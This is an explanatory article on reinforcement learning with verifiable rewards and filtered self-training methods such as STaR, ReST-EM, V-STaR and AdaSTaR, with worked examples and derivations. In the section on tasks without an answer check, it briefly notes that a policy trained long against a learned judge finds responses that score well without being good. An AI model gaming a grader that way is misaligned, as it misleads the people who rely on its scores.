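# Reinforcement Learning on a Model's Own Correct Reasoning: How Filtering by Answer Adds a Training Signal

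## Background: sampled reasoning, answer checks and the question of new signal

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on its own attempts at problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several attempts at each problem, the program marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the right ones more probable. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, names OpenAI's o1 and the openly released DeepSeek R1 as the first models to use RLVR successfully. To train R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, DeepSeek sampled 16 attempts per question and rewarded correct final answers and a prescribed layout, without using human-written solutions as targets. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition in which every answer is a number, rose from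 15.6% to 77.9%.

In that run, R1-Zero trained only on attempts it had generated itself, so it is not obvious how it could learn anything new from them. Such training can also cause model collapse, which Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) reported in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. A model that trains repeatedly on its own output covers an ever narrower range of text. Rare facts and styles become less frequent, and small mistakes grow from one round to the next. Lambert associates these failures mostly with unfiltered, repetitive output from a single model, and thinks that strong quality filters and some human data largely prevent them. *Know Thyself, Teach Thyself* (2026) likewise links the danger to training without external feedback. RLVR does filter the model's attempts, using answer checks that come from outside the model.

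### Probabilities, sampling and traces

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Take a small problem:

> A museum ticket costs 12 euros for an adult and half that for a child. What do two adults and three children pay?

If the response so far ends in "24 + 18 =", a competent model might give "42" a probability of 0.97 and spread the remaining 0.03 over all other tokens. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its $L$ tokens, each conditional on what came before:

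$$P_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{L} P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

In reinforcement learning, a model viewed as a probability distribution over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$ is called a policy, written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a response of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a probability of 0.36.

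To produce text, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it, and repeats. This is sampling, and it explains why the same model can answer the ticket problem with 42 on one attempt and 30 on the next. A setting called temperature controls how much the attempts vary. The model first computes a raw score $z_i$ for each token, and the temperature $T$ divides these scores before they become probabilities:

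$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the more likely token's probability to 0.94, and raising the temperature to 2 reduces it to 0.67. Training on sampled attempts needs some of this randomness, because an answer check can't separate correct attempts from incorrect ones if all the attempts are the same.

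Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before the final answer. That text is the reasoning trace, also known as a chain of thought. Two traces that a model might plausibly sample for the ticket problem are:

> Trace A: Two adults pay 2 × 12 = 24. A child pays 12 ÷ 2 = 6, so three children pay 3 × 6 = 18. Together that is 24 + 18 = 42. Answer: 42.

> Trace B: There are five visitors, and 5 × 12 = 60. Children pay half, so 60 ÷ 2 = 30. Answer: 30.

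Trace A is correct. Trace B mistakenly applies the children's discount to the adults, though its arithmetic is correct and it reads as fluently as Trace A.

Writing out the steps can change a model's answer. In *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025) asked models to subtract $1/x$ from $(x+1)(x^2-1)/(x^3-x)$ and give the value when $x$ is $\pi$. The expression simplifies to 1 whatever $x$ is, yet strong models of the time, including GPT-4o, never got it right when they answered immediately. When told to think step by step, a model could factor the numerator and denominator, cancel, and arrive at 1. Of several proposed explanations, Xiang and colleagues favour the one that a model does a limited amount of computation per token, so a longer trace lets it use more computation to reach the answer.

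### Fine-tuning, distillation and KL divergence

Supervised fine-tuning continues a model's training on chosen pairs of prompts and responses. It adjusts the weights to lower a loss, the negative log-probability of the target tokens, averaged over the examples:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{L} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The three-token response above has a loss of $-\ln 0.36 \approx 1.02$. If training raises the probability of each token to 0.9, the loss drops to about 0.32. The formula doesn't depend on whether the response is correct, so fine-tuning on trace B lowers the loss on that trace and makes the model more likely to halve the adults' fares. Any step that improves the targets therefore has to come before the loss is computed.

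Ordinary distillation trains a weaker model, the student, to imitate targets produced by a stronger model, the teacher. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained the student to match the teacher's full set of probabilities, which carry more information than a label alone. For an image of a BMW, for example, the teacher may give "garbage truck" a low probability that is still much higher than the one for "carrot". On handwritten digits, their small network made 146 errors when trained without the teacher and 74 when also trained to match the teacher, which made 67.

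Distilling a language model often just means fine-tuning the student on responses that the teacher wrote. *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (2026) classifies this as off-policy training because the student learns from another model's text. On-policy data comes from the current version of the model being trained.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution, $P$, is from another, $Q$:

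$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{x} P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The KL divergence between two policies is zero when they are identical. Suppose a policy answers the ticket problem with 42 half the time and 30 half the time, and training shifts this to 80% and 20%. The divergence of the new policy from the old is $0.8 \ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 \ln(0.2/0.5) \approx 0.19$. The divergence of the old policy from the new is 0.22, so the order matters. RLVR runs often include a small penalty on the divergence from a saved reference copy of the model, to discourage the policy from drifting far. DeepSeek set the penalty's weight to 0.001 for R1-Zero.

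KL divergence also makes the opening puzzle precise. When a student $p$ trains on text from a fixed teacher $q$, its average loss per token is the cross-entropy $H(q,p)$, and Lambert splits this into two parts:

$$H(q,p) = H(q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$$

The first part, the teacher's entropy, measures how unpredictable the teacher's text is, and the student cannot change it. Training can only reduce the second part, the divergence between the teacher's distribution and the student's. If the model is its own teacher, with the same prompts and a sampling temperature of 1, the two distributions are identical and the divergence is already zero. A single batch of samples will still change the weights slightly, because it over-represents some traces and under-represents others, but these changes average out to zero over many batches. For a model to gain from its own text, something has to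 make the two distributions differ, such as a filter on the samples, a reward, a different temperature, or extra material in the teacher's prompt.

### Rewards and pass@k

A reward is a number that grades a response. The simplest reward in RLVR is 1 for a final answer that passes the check and 0 for one that fails, so trace A gets 1 and trace B gets 0. The policy's expected reward on a problem is then the probability that a single attempt is correct. The average of that probability over a set of problems is pass@1, or ordinary accuracy.

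Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. For independent attempts that each succeed with probability $p$, it equals $1-(1-p)^k$. Pass@k can differ greatly from single-attempt accuracy. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs. On three example problems from the paper, a single attempt succeeded with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Ten attempts at the second problem would include a correct program about 84% of the time, while a hundred attempts at the third would include one only about 39% of the time. Across all 164 test problems, Codex solved 28.8% with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred.

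In practice nobody knows $p$, and plugging an estimate of it into the formula gives a biased result. Chen and colleagues instead draw $n$ samples, count the $c$ correct ones, and work out the chance that a random subset of size $k$ contains at least one of them:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

With one correct sample out of four, this estimate of pass@2 is 0.5, while the plug-in formula gives 0.44. The estimate assumes that the samples are independent draws from the model. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) warns against misusing it by counting the test cases of one submitted program as separate attempts.

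For one Codex model with 679 million parameters, the best sampling temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A higher temperature makes the samples more varied, which helps when only one of a hundred attempts has to succeed. With a single attempt, it is better to stay close to the model's most likely outputs.

### Which tasks allow an answer check

Mathematics with known answers is the standard case for answer checking. In Lambert's example, the model must sum the primes below 20 and put its result in a marked box. A short program extracts the result and compares it with 77, without checking the model's reasoning. A correct answer in an unexpected format can fail an exact match, so modern systems often add symbolic simplification, as Bista (2026) notes in *Reinforcement Learning*.

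For code, the check runs the program against tests. For example, a function for Fibonacci numbers should return 0, 1 and 55 for the inputs 0, 1 and 10. Some training set-ups give a reward only when every test passes, while others give partial credit for the share of tests passed. For formal proofs, a proof checker such as Lean or Isabelle accepts or rejects the proof. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds games, where the result is a win or a loss, and factual questions whose answers can be checked against a database.

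A trainer can check an answer without a stored solution. Lambert, who worked on the project that coined the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), recalls that the method was originally going to be called reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards. "Verifiable" fits better because many different programs can pass the same tests, and a trainer can reward any of them without having written one.

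Much of what people ask of language models has no such check. Lambert contrasts the sum of primes with a request to explain opportunity cost, where a grader has to weigh clarity, completeness and helpfulness. DeepSeek gives writing as an example of a task where a reliable reward is hard to build. A second model can act as judge, but the longer a policy trains against a learned judge, the more likely it is to find responses that score well without being good. For tasks without a reliable signal, DeepSeek therefore relied on human annotation and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps. Rubrics, lists of criteria written for a particular prompt, make part of the grading checkable. A grader can count whether a reply lists exactly five museum artifacts, but still has to judge whether its language is engaging.

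Even where a check exists, it tests only part of what makes a response good. Unit tests often miss edge cases, as *TritonRL* (2025) points out, so a program can pass them and still be wrong. Correct attempts may also be rare. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026), the reward is less noisy than in training on human preferences, but the hard part becomes finding any response that earns it.

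### Own outputs with and without an outside check

The Codex experiments provide an early measurement of how much a correctness check adds to a model's own judgement. Codex-S, a version further fine-tuned on correct standalone functions, solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample. Chen and colleagues then drew a hundred samples per problem and compared two ways of picking one. Picking the sample with the highest average log-probability per token, in effect the model's own top choice, solved 44.5%. Picking a sample that passed the unit tests solved 77.5%. No method of picking from those samples could score higher than 77.5%, because the same tests were used for selection and grading. The experiment also did not train the model on the selected samples. Still, the model's own ranking gained only about 7 points over a single sample, while selection by unit tests gained about 40.

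A model can improve without outside help. Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, found that a small model got worse at coding when fine-tuned on its own unfiltered programs, but improved when it first judged which of its solutions to keep. They also cite an earlier method, Simple Self-Distillation, which improved code generation using unfiltered outputs.

A model can be trained on its own outputs using either an outside source, such as an answer key, a set of tests or a proof checker, or its own judgements to decide which outputs to reinforce. For the ticket problem, an answer key containing 42 separates trace A from trace B even if the model assigns B a higher probability. Without the key, only the model's own probabilities and judgements can guide the choice, and those may favour B.

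## The loop: sample attempts, keep the correct ones, retrain

The simplest way to train a model on its correct attempts is filtered self-training, which fine-tunes it on the traces that pass the answer check. *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner; Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced an influential version that repeats this step in a loop. At the time, teaching a model to write out its reasoning usually meant collecting thousands of human-written traces, which was expensive. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt was cheaper but generally less accurate than fine-tuning a model to answer directly. STaR needs about ten worked examples and a large set of problems with known answers.

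### The STaR algorithm

Each round of STaR has five steps:

1. Put the worked examples in front of each problem. This is a few-shot prompt, and it leads the model to write a trace in the same style before it answers.
2. Let the current model attempt every problem once. STaR uses greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, so a second attempt would come out the same.
3. Compare each final answer with the known one, and keep the traces whose answers match. Nothing checks the steps themselves.
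4. Fine-tune the original pretrained model on the traces that remain.
5. Use the newly trained model to attempt the problems again, and repeat until accuracy stops improving.

Step 4 retrains the original model each round, rather than the latest one, to limit overfitting. Progress therefore carries over between rounds only through the training set, which the latest model generates anew each time.

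Suppose the first model answers the ticket problem with trace B, which halves the adults' fares. Its answer of 30 fails the check, so the problem contributes nothing to the first training set. Fine-tuning on traces for other problems may still make the model better at working out who gets a discount. If it writes trace A in the second round, that trace enters the next training set. Zelikman and colleagues point out that this procedure approximates a policy gradient with the same pass-or-fail reward as RLVR.

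The STaR experiments used GPT-J, an openly available model with 6 billion parameters. The first task was to add two numbers of up to five digits, writing a trace that worked through the columns and carries. With worked examples in its prompt but no fine-tuning, GPT-J got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right. After 16 rounds of STaR, its accuracy across all lengths was 89.5%. Fine-tuning GPT-J on 10,000 sums without traces gave 76.3%.

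The other two tasks were CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps.

| Training of GPT-J | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None, worked examples in the prompt | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuning on answers alone | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with hints for failed problems | 72.5% | 10.7% |

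On CommonsenseQA, STaR came close to the 73.0% accuracy of a fine-tuned GPT-3, a model about 30 times larger. But GPT-3 was trained to answer directly, without writing out its reasoning, so the comparison reflects the benefit of written reasoning as well as the loop. Even without hints, STaR beat fine-tuning on answers alone while using only about 70% of the training questions.

With five options, a random guess passes the check a fifth of the time, so some accepted traces must have been poor. The model's explanations still seem to have improved. Twenty crowdworkers ranked explanations for questions that GPT-J had answered correctly both with prompting alone and after STaR, and they were 30% more likely to rank the STaR explanation higher.

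### Problems the model never solves

When the model gets a problem wrong, the loop keeps no trace for it, so the model doesn't train on it. The model may learn to solve it later by training on other problems, but the loop stalls once a round brings no newly solved problems. On GSM8K, STaR without hints ended up training on only a quarter of the problems.

The loop also needs a starting model that solves some problems for the right reasons. Zelikman and colleagues could not get it to work with GPT-2, an older and smaller model, even on addition. Koh, Oh and colleagues (2025) found the same limit in *AdaSTaR*. None of the STaR variants they tried improved Llama 3.2 3B on GSM8K, while Qwen 2.5 3B, which is similar in size but stronger in mathematics, did improve.

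STaR gets traces for failed problems from a second attempt, which Zelikman and colleagues call rationalization. The program marks the correct answer in the prompt and asks the model for a trace that leads to it. For the ticket problem, the model would see that the answer is 42 and might work backwards to trace A. If the new attempt ends in 42, the program stores the new trace with the problem but without the hint, so the training example looks as if the model had solved the problem unaided.

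An ordinary attempt samples a trace $r$ from $p(r \mid x)$, where $x$ is the problem. Rationalization samples from $p(r \mid x, y)$, where $y$ is the correct answer. A good trace can be very rare under the first distribution and common under the second.

Hints helped most with addition. After one round with them, accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32%, and the model went on to learn sums of several lengths at once. Without hints, it was generally poor at each length until it had mastered the one before. Hints raised accuracy by 3.7 points on CommonsenseQA but only 0.6 on GSM8K, where rationalization supplied traces for 0.5% of the training problems, perhaps because knowing that the answer to a word problem is 42 gives little help in deciding which quantities to multiply.

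A model that is given the answer can also write a trace that reaches it without a valid argument. In preliminary experiments for *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) found that rationalization produced many more solutions that had the correct answer but incorrect reasoning. Koh and colleagues turned rationalization off for their mathematics datasets because it lowered performance.

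Zelikman and colleagues tried sampling more attempts at higher temperatures, 0.5 and 0.7, but got worse models because more of the correct answers came from bad reasoning. On addition problems, the reasoning traces eventually became meaningless. Later researchers got good results at 0.7, but with stronger models. That may explain the difference, if stronger models reach fewer of their correct answers by luck.

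More sampling doesn't remove the problem entirely. In *Better, Faster*, Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B attempt roughly 8,300 medical exam questions ten times each, and the model never reached a correct answer on more than 500 of the questions. They search the failed traces for a point where the model had reached the right answer before abandoning it, cut the trace there, and ask the model to answer at once. If none of a question's failed traces contains such a point, the question still supplies no training examples. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes another repair, Re-ReST, in which a separate component corrects failed attempts using feedback from the task environment.

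### Expert iteration and the successors of STaR

The idea for STaR came partly from expert iteration, which Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) developed for the board game Hex in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. In Hex, each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The method pairs a neural network, the apprentice, with a tree search, the expert. The network picks moves instantly, while the search simulates 10,000 continuations before each move. Every round has three parts:

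1. The apprentice plays against itself to produce a set of positions.
2. The expert searches for a good move in each position, and a new apprentice trains to imitate the results.
3. The new apprentice guides the next search towards promising moves, which makes the expert stronger.

The third part has a large effect. A search guided by a trained network won 97% of games against the same search without one, while doubling the number of simulations instead gave a win rate of only 56%. The final program won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former champion program, when both used 10,000 iterations per move. DeepMind independently developed AlphaGo Zero, which applied essentially the same algorithm to Go.

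STaR keeps the cycle of imitation, but its expert, an answer check, is much weaker. In Hex, the search can find moves that the network would hardly ever choose, and it improves as the network does. The answer check stays the same and can only accept or reject what the model has written, so any new solution has to come from the model's own sampling or from a hint.

In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) used a single-round method, rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT). They fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA models on the human-written solutions in GSM8K, then sampled 100 attempts per problem. They removed attempts with wrong answers or faulty arithmetic, along with near-duplicates. They added the remaining attempts to the human solutions, then fine-tuned the pretrained models on the combined set.

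RFT raised the accuracy of LLaMA-7B from 35.9% to 41.7% and that of LLaMA-13B from 43.0% to 49.1%, but LLaMA-33B stayed at about 54.5%. It produced the most correct attempts, 88.7 out of 100 on average, but only 2.8 of them differed in their calculations, compared with 5.3 for the 7B model. Yuan and colleagues think the 33B model had overfitted the training problems and kept repeating the same solutions. Pooling traces from four models raised LLaMA-7B to 49.3%, although it was then learning from other models as well as from itself.

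Singh and colleagues combined heavy sampling with several rounds in a method called ReST-EM. EM stands for expectation-maximization, a statistical procedure that alternates between two steps. In ReST-EM, one step samples and filters attempts, and the other fine-tunes the model on those that remain. The method uses no hints and does not fine-tune on human-written solutions. It raised the test accuracy of Google's PaLM 2-L by 6.3 points on MATH, a collection of competition problems, and by 6.4 points on APPS, a set of programming tasks.

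Singh and colleagues also fine-tuned two copies of the model on about 5,000 MATH problems that it could solve, one on a single human solution per problem and the other on a single correct solution by the model. The copy trained on the model's own solutions did better. They suggest that the model learns more easily from text that resembles its own. If so, filtered self-training helps partly because the traces are in a familiar style, and not only because their answers were checked.

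All these methods discard failed attempts, or at most replace them. *V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) uses them as well. It trains a generator on the correct attempts and a ranking model on pairs of correct and incorrect attempts at the same problem. Training the ranking model raises the probability it gives to the correct attempt in each pair relative to the incorrect one. At test time, the generator writes many solutions and the ranking model picks one.

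With three rounds of 16 attempts per problem, V-STaR scored 6 to 17 points higher in mathematics and 4 to 12 points higher on code than earlier self-training and ranking methods. Its lead over STaR is partly due to more computation at test time, since V-STaR chose from 64 attempts per problem while STaR was scored on a single attempt. In the code experiments, the ranking model improved more from round to round than the generator did. Using the ranking model to choose which correct attempts to train on did not help substantially. The failed attempts therefore mainly helped with selecting answers after training.

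### What enters the training set

Correct traces do not come evenly from all problems. Suppose there are 100 problems and the model attempts each one eight times. It solves 40 easy problems 90% of the time, 30 medium ones 50% of the time and 20 hard ones 10% of the time, and it never solves the last 10. On average, the training set then looks like this:

| Problems | Success rate | Correct traces | Share | At most 2 per problem | Share |
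|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 easy | 90% | 288 | 68% | 80 | 52% |
| 30 medium | 50% | 120 | 28% | 59 | 38% |
| 20 hard | 10% | 16 | 4% | 15 | 10% |
| 10 unsolved | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| Total | | 424 | 100% | 154 | 100% |

An easy problem supplies 7.2 traces on average and a hard one 0.8, so each easy problem counts nine times as much in fine-tuning, even though the model has little left to learn from it. All eight attempts at a hard problem fail with probability $0.9^8 \approx 0.43$, so about nine of the 20 hard problems supply no traces.

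Now suppose training raises the success rates to 95%, 70% and 20%. In the next round, the hard problems supply 32 traces instead of 16, and about 17 of these problems supply at least one. The loop is working, but easy problems still make up 60% of the training set. The last 10 problems can enter the set only if training on the other 90 enables the model to solve them.

The right-hand side of the table shows the data with at most two traces per problem. This cap removes almost two thirds of the data but hardly any of the hard traces, whose share rises from 4% to 10%. Singh and colleagues similarly kept at most 10 solutions per problem.

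### Samples, duplicates and restarts

Taking more samples mainly helps by producing traces for more of the hard problems. With 32 attempts instead of eight, about 19 of the 20 hard problems in the example would supply at least one trace. Without a cap on traces per problem, easy and hard problems would both supply four times as many, so the proportions would stay the same. With a cap of 10, an easy problem supplies 10 traces and a hard one about 3.2, so the ratio falls from 9:1 to roughly 3:1.

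Further samples also bring fewer new solutions. For LLaMA-7B, Yuan and colleagues found that going from 25 to 100 attempts raised the number of different solutions per problem only from 2.9 to 5.3. They count traces with the same equations in the same order as duplicates. Trace A, for example, multiplies out the adult and child fares separately, while another solution to the ticket problem might treat three children as 1.5 adults and calculate 3.5 × 12 = 42. Removing duplicates would keep both solutions but drop a reworded copy of trace A. It gave better results for three of the four models they compared and made training much faster.

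Spreading a fixed number of attempts over several rounds helps because later attempts come from a better model. On MATH, PaLM 2-L reached 40.3% after a single round with three times the usual samples, compared with 41.9% after three ordinary rounds. Hosseini and colleagues likewise got better results from three rounds of 16 attempts than from one round of 48. But on APPS, which has only 2,342 training problems, a second round of ReST-EM lowered test accuracy. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, since accuracy on the training problems kept rising.

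Researchers disagree about whether each round should start from the original model or continue from the latest one. STaR, ReST-EM and V-STaR restart from the original. In Singh and colleagues' comparison, the two approaches gave similar accuracy on APPS, but the restarted model did substantially better on HumanEval, a programming test outside the training data. In Koh and colleagues' experiments, continuing raised ordinary STaR's average accuracy on the trained task from 73.6% to 79.0% and used less computation. The two results are compatible if continued training makes a model better at the trained task but less adaptable to others. However, the experiments also used different models and datasets.

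### AdaSTaR and the surplus of easy problems

A cap limits the number of traces per problem in one round, but easy problems can still return in every round. Koh and colleagues measured this for STaR on a set of school science questions. Over ten rounds, the model trained on hard questions once or twice and on easy ones 10 to 13 times. The imbalance persisted across six datasets, where 91% of the problems in the most-trained quarter and 72% of those in the least-trained quarter were still in the same quarter three rounds later.

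AdaSTaR changes which problems the model attempts. It prioritizes the problems the model has gone longest without attempting and, among those, the ones with the lowest success rate last time. Both numbers are already available from earlier rounds, so tracking them adds almost no overhead.

A second rule limits this while the model is weak. If the model's training accuracy is $\alpha$, AdaSTaR updates its records for only a fraction $\alpha^2$ of the problems the model has just attempted, starting with those of highest priority. At 50% accuracy, three quarters of the problems, including many of the easier ones, keep their old records and are likely to come up again soon. At 90% accuracy, only about a fifth keep their old records.

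On six reasoning benchmarks, AdaSTaR matched or beat the accuracy of every other method tested, and used an average of 58.6% less training computation than the most accurate alternative. The saving in computation is more convincing than the gains in accuracy, which were modest. AdaSTaR averaged 77.8%, compared with 75.9% for the same loop with random selection, and the two tied on GSM8K. Koh and colleagues used a single random seed throughout, so some of the smaller differences may be noise.

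When selection favoured hard problems without the second rule, average accuracy fell to 68.3%, and accuracy on a test of causal reasoning fell from 95.6% to 52.4%. Koh and colleagues attribute this to lower-quality accepted traces. They had GPT-4o inspect samples from four datasets, and it found 9% more traces with a correct answer but flawed reasoning when the selection favoured hard problems. In one, a mail carrier had 24 pieces of junk mail for a block of six houses. The model misread the six houses as six blocks, divided 24 by 6, and got the correct answer of 4.

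## Why keeping correct traces raises accuracy: the link to policy gradients

Filtered self-training accepts some bad reasoning, such as the mail-carrier trace that reached 4 by misreading the question. Accuracy can still rise because sound reasoning passes the answer check more often than unsound reasoning, so it makes up a larger share of the accepted traces than of the original samples. Three short derivations make this precise and connect filtered self-training to the policy gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises expected reward fastest.

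### Unfiltered samples have no preferred direction

Fine-tuning on a response $y$ moves the weights along $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the direction that raises the log-probability of that response fastest. If a model trains on all its own samples, the average direction is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)} = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

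The first step uses the rule that the derivative of a quantity's logarithm is the quantity's derivative divided by the quantity. The last step holds because the probabilities add up to 1 whatever the weights are.

For the ticket problem, suppose the model can write only trace A, with probability 0.3, or trace B, with probability 0.7, and that a single score determines these probabilities. Training on A raises the score by 0.7, and training on B lowers it by 0.3. Ten typical samples contain three copies of A and seven of B, so the increases and decreases each total 2.1. They cancel out because the rarer trace changes the score more each time it appears.

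Rewarding samples at random doesn't change this average. In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) trained a model on counting problems with coin-flip rewards, and its accuracy fell from 67.3% to 47.7%. The same recipe with rewards for correct answers reached 78.7%. Each figure comes from a single run, but the drop suggests that noise can damage a model even when the updates have no preferred direction.

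### A 0/1 reward gives the gradient of accuracy

Now let $r(x,y)$ be 1 if the response passes the answer check and 0 if it fails, and multiply each sample's direction by its reward:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = \nabla_\theta \sum_{y\ \text{correct}} \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(x)$$

Here $p_\theta(x)$ is the probability that a single attempt at problem $x$ is correct. In the ticket example, only the three copies of A still count. They raise the score by 2.1 over ten samples, or 0.21 per sample. This equals the rate at which the probability of a correct answer grows with the score.

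This is the REINFORCE estimator, which Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, trace to a 1992 paper by Ronald Williams. Because the reward only multiplies a gradient that comes from the model, the answer check can be any program and doesn't need to be differentiable. One small fine-tuning step on the accepted traces, weighted equally, is also a REINFORCE step.

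A real fine-tuning run takes many steps on the same traces, and after the first step they no longer come from the current model. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) proves that such a run still maximizes a lower bound on accuracy. Let $\pi_{\text{old}}$ be the policy that produced the samples. Accuracy under the new policy is an average over the old samples, with each one reweighted by the ratio $u = \pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{old}}$. Since $u \geq 1 + \log u$ for every positive $u$,

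$$p_\theta(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\left[r\,u\right] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\left[r\left(1 + \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\right)\right]$$

Training can change only the term with $\log \pi_\theta$, which is the fine-tuning objective on accepted traces. The two sides of the bound are equal while the model matches the policy that produced the samples. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) notes that the bound loosens as the model moves away from that policy.

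### Fitting the accepted traces exactly

If fine-tuning fits the accepted traces perfectly, the new policy is the old one conditioned on success:

$$\pi^{+}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)}{p_\theta(x)}$$

Filtering sets the probability of every incorrect trace to zero and divides the probability of each correct trace by $p_\theta(x)$, the model's accuracy on $x$. If the accuracy is 0.3, every correct trace becomes about 3.3 times as likely, so their probabilities relative to each other stay the same. According to *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025), the resulting policy is the closest to the original in KL divergence among all policies that always answer correctly.

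This policy is always right on the training problems, but that could be mere memorization, so its accuracy on new problems matters more. Suppose the model begins each trace by choosing between two strategies with equal probability, such as working out each visitor's fare separately or adjusting a total at the end. The first strategy succeeds on 90% of problems and the second on 20%. Suppose also that any change in how often the model chooses each strategy also applies to new problems.

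Out of 100 attempts, 45 are correct and use the first strategy, and 10 are correct and use the second. The first strategy therefore makes up 45/55, or 82%, of the accepted traces. A model that fits these traces exactly will use the first strategy 82% of the time on new problems.

| Exact rounds | Share of first strategy | Accuracy with the filter | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 55.0% | 55.0% |
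| 1 | 81.8% | 77.3% | 55.0% |
| 2 | 95.3% | 86.7% | 55.0% |
| 3 | 98.9% | 89.2% | 55.0% |

Without the filter, the training set contains both strategies equally, so the model keeps choosing between them as it did before. With the filter, the second round needs new samples to improve the model further. More training on the first round's traces would leave the model at 82%, because it already fits them.

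The gain in each round follows a simple formula. Let the model choose strategy $i$ with probability $w_i$, let $s_i$ be that strategy's success rate, and let $\bar{s} = \sum_i w_i s_i$ be the overall accuracy. Filtering changes each $w_i$ to $w_i s_i / \bar{s}$, so

$$\bar{s}_{\text{new}} - \bar{s} = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i^2}{\bar{s}} - \bar{s} = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(s)}{\bar{s}}$$

In the first round, the success rates have a variance of $0.35^2 = 0.1225$. Dividing by the mean, 0.55, gives a gain of 22.3 points. In the second round, the variance is 0.0729 and the mean is 0.773, which gives a gain of 9.4 points. Because a variance can't be negative, an exact round never lowers accuracy under these assumptions. Accuracy doesn't change when all strategies work equally well, and this model's accuracy can never exceed 90%, the success rate of its better strategy. Similarly, *Self-Consuming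 Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves that retraining a model only on a curated selection of its own samples raises the expected reward, while the variance of the reward vanishes.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

When an RLVR run penalizes divergence from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ with weight $\beta$, the policy that maximizes reward minus penalty is

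$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

With a 0/1 reward, the optimal policy raises the probability of every correct trace relative to the incorrect ones by the same factor, $e^{1/\beta}$. If the reference policy is right 30% of the time and $\beta$ is 0.5, the factor is 7.4 and the optimal policy is right 76% of the time. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the optimal policy approaches the reference policy conditioned on a correct answer.

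When the reference is the current policy, $\pi^{*}$ is a mixture of that policy and the same policy conditioned on a correct answer. Training on samples from the unconditioned policy has no effect on average, so only the correct traces determine the direction of the update. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* that fine-tuning on samples from $\pi^{*}$ initially moves the model in the same direction as the policy gradient.

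*Exploring the Limit of Outcome Reward for Learning Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) introduces a method called OREAL and proves a similar result for best-of-N sampling, which draws $N$ attempts and keeps the best. With right-or-wrong feedback, imitating the correct attempts it keeps is enough to learn the KL-regularized optimum. This makes sense because best-of-N sampling and KL-regularized training both change the total probability of a correct answer without changing the relative probabilities of different correct traces.

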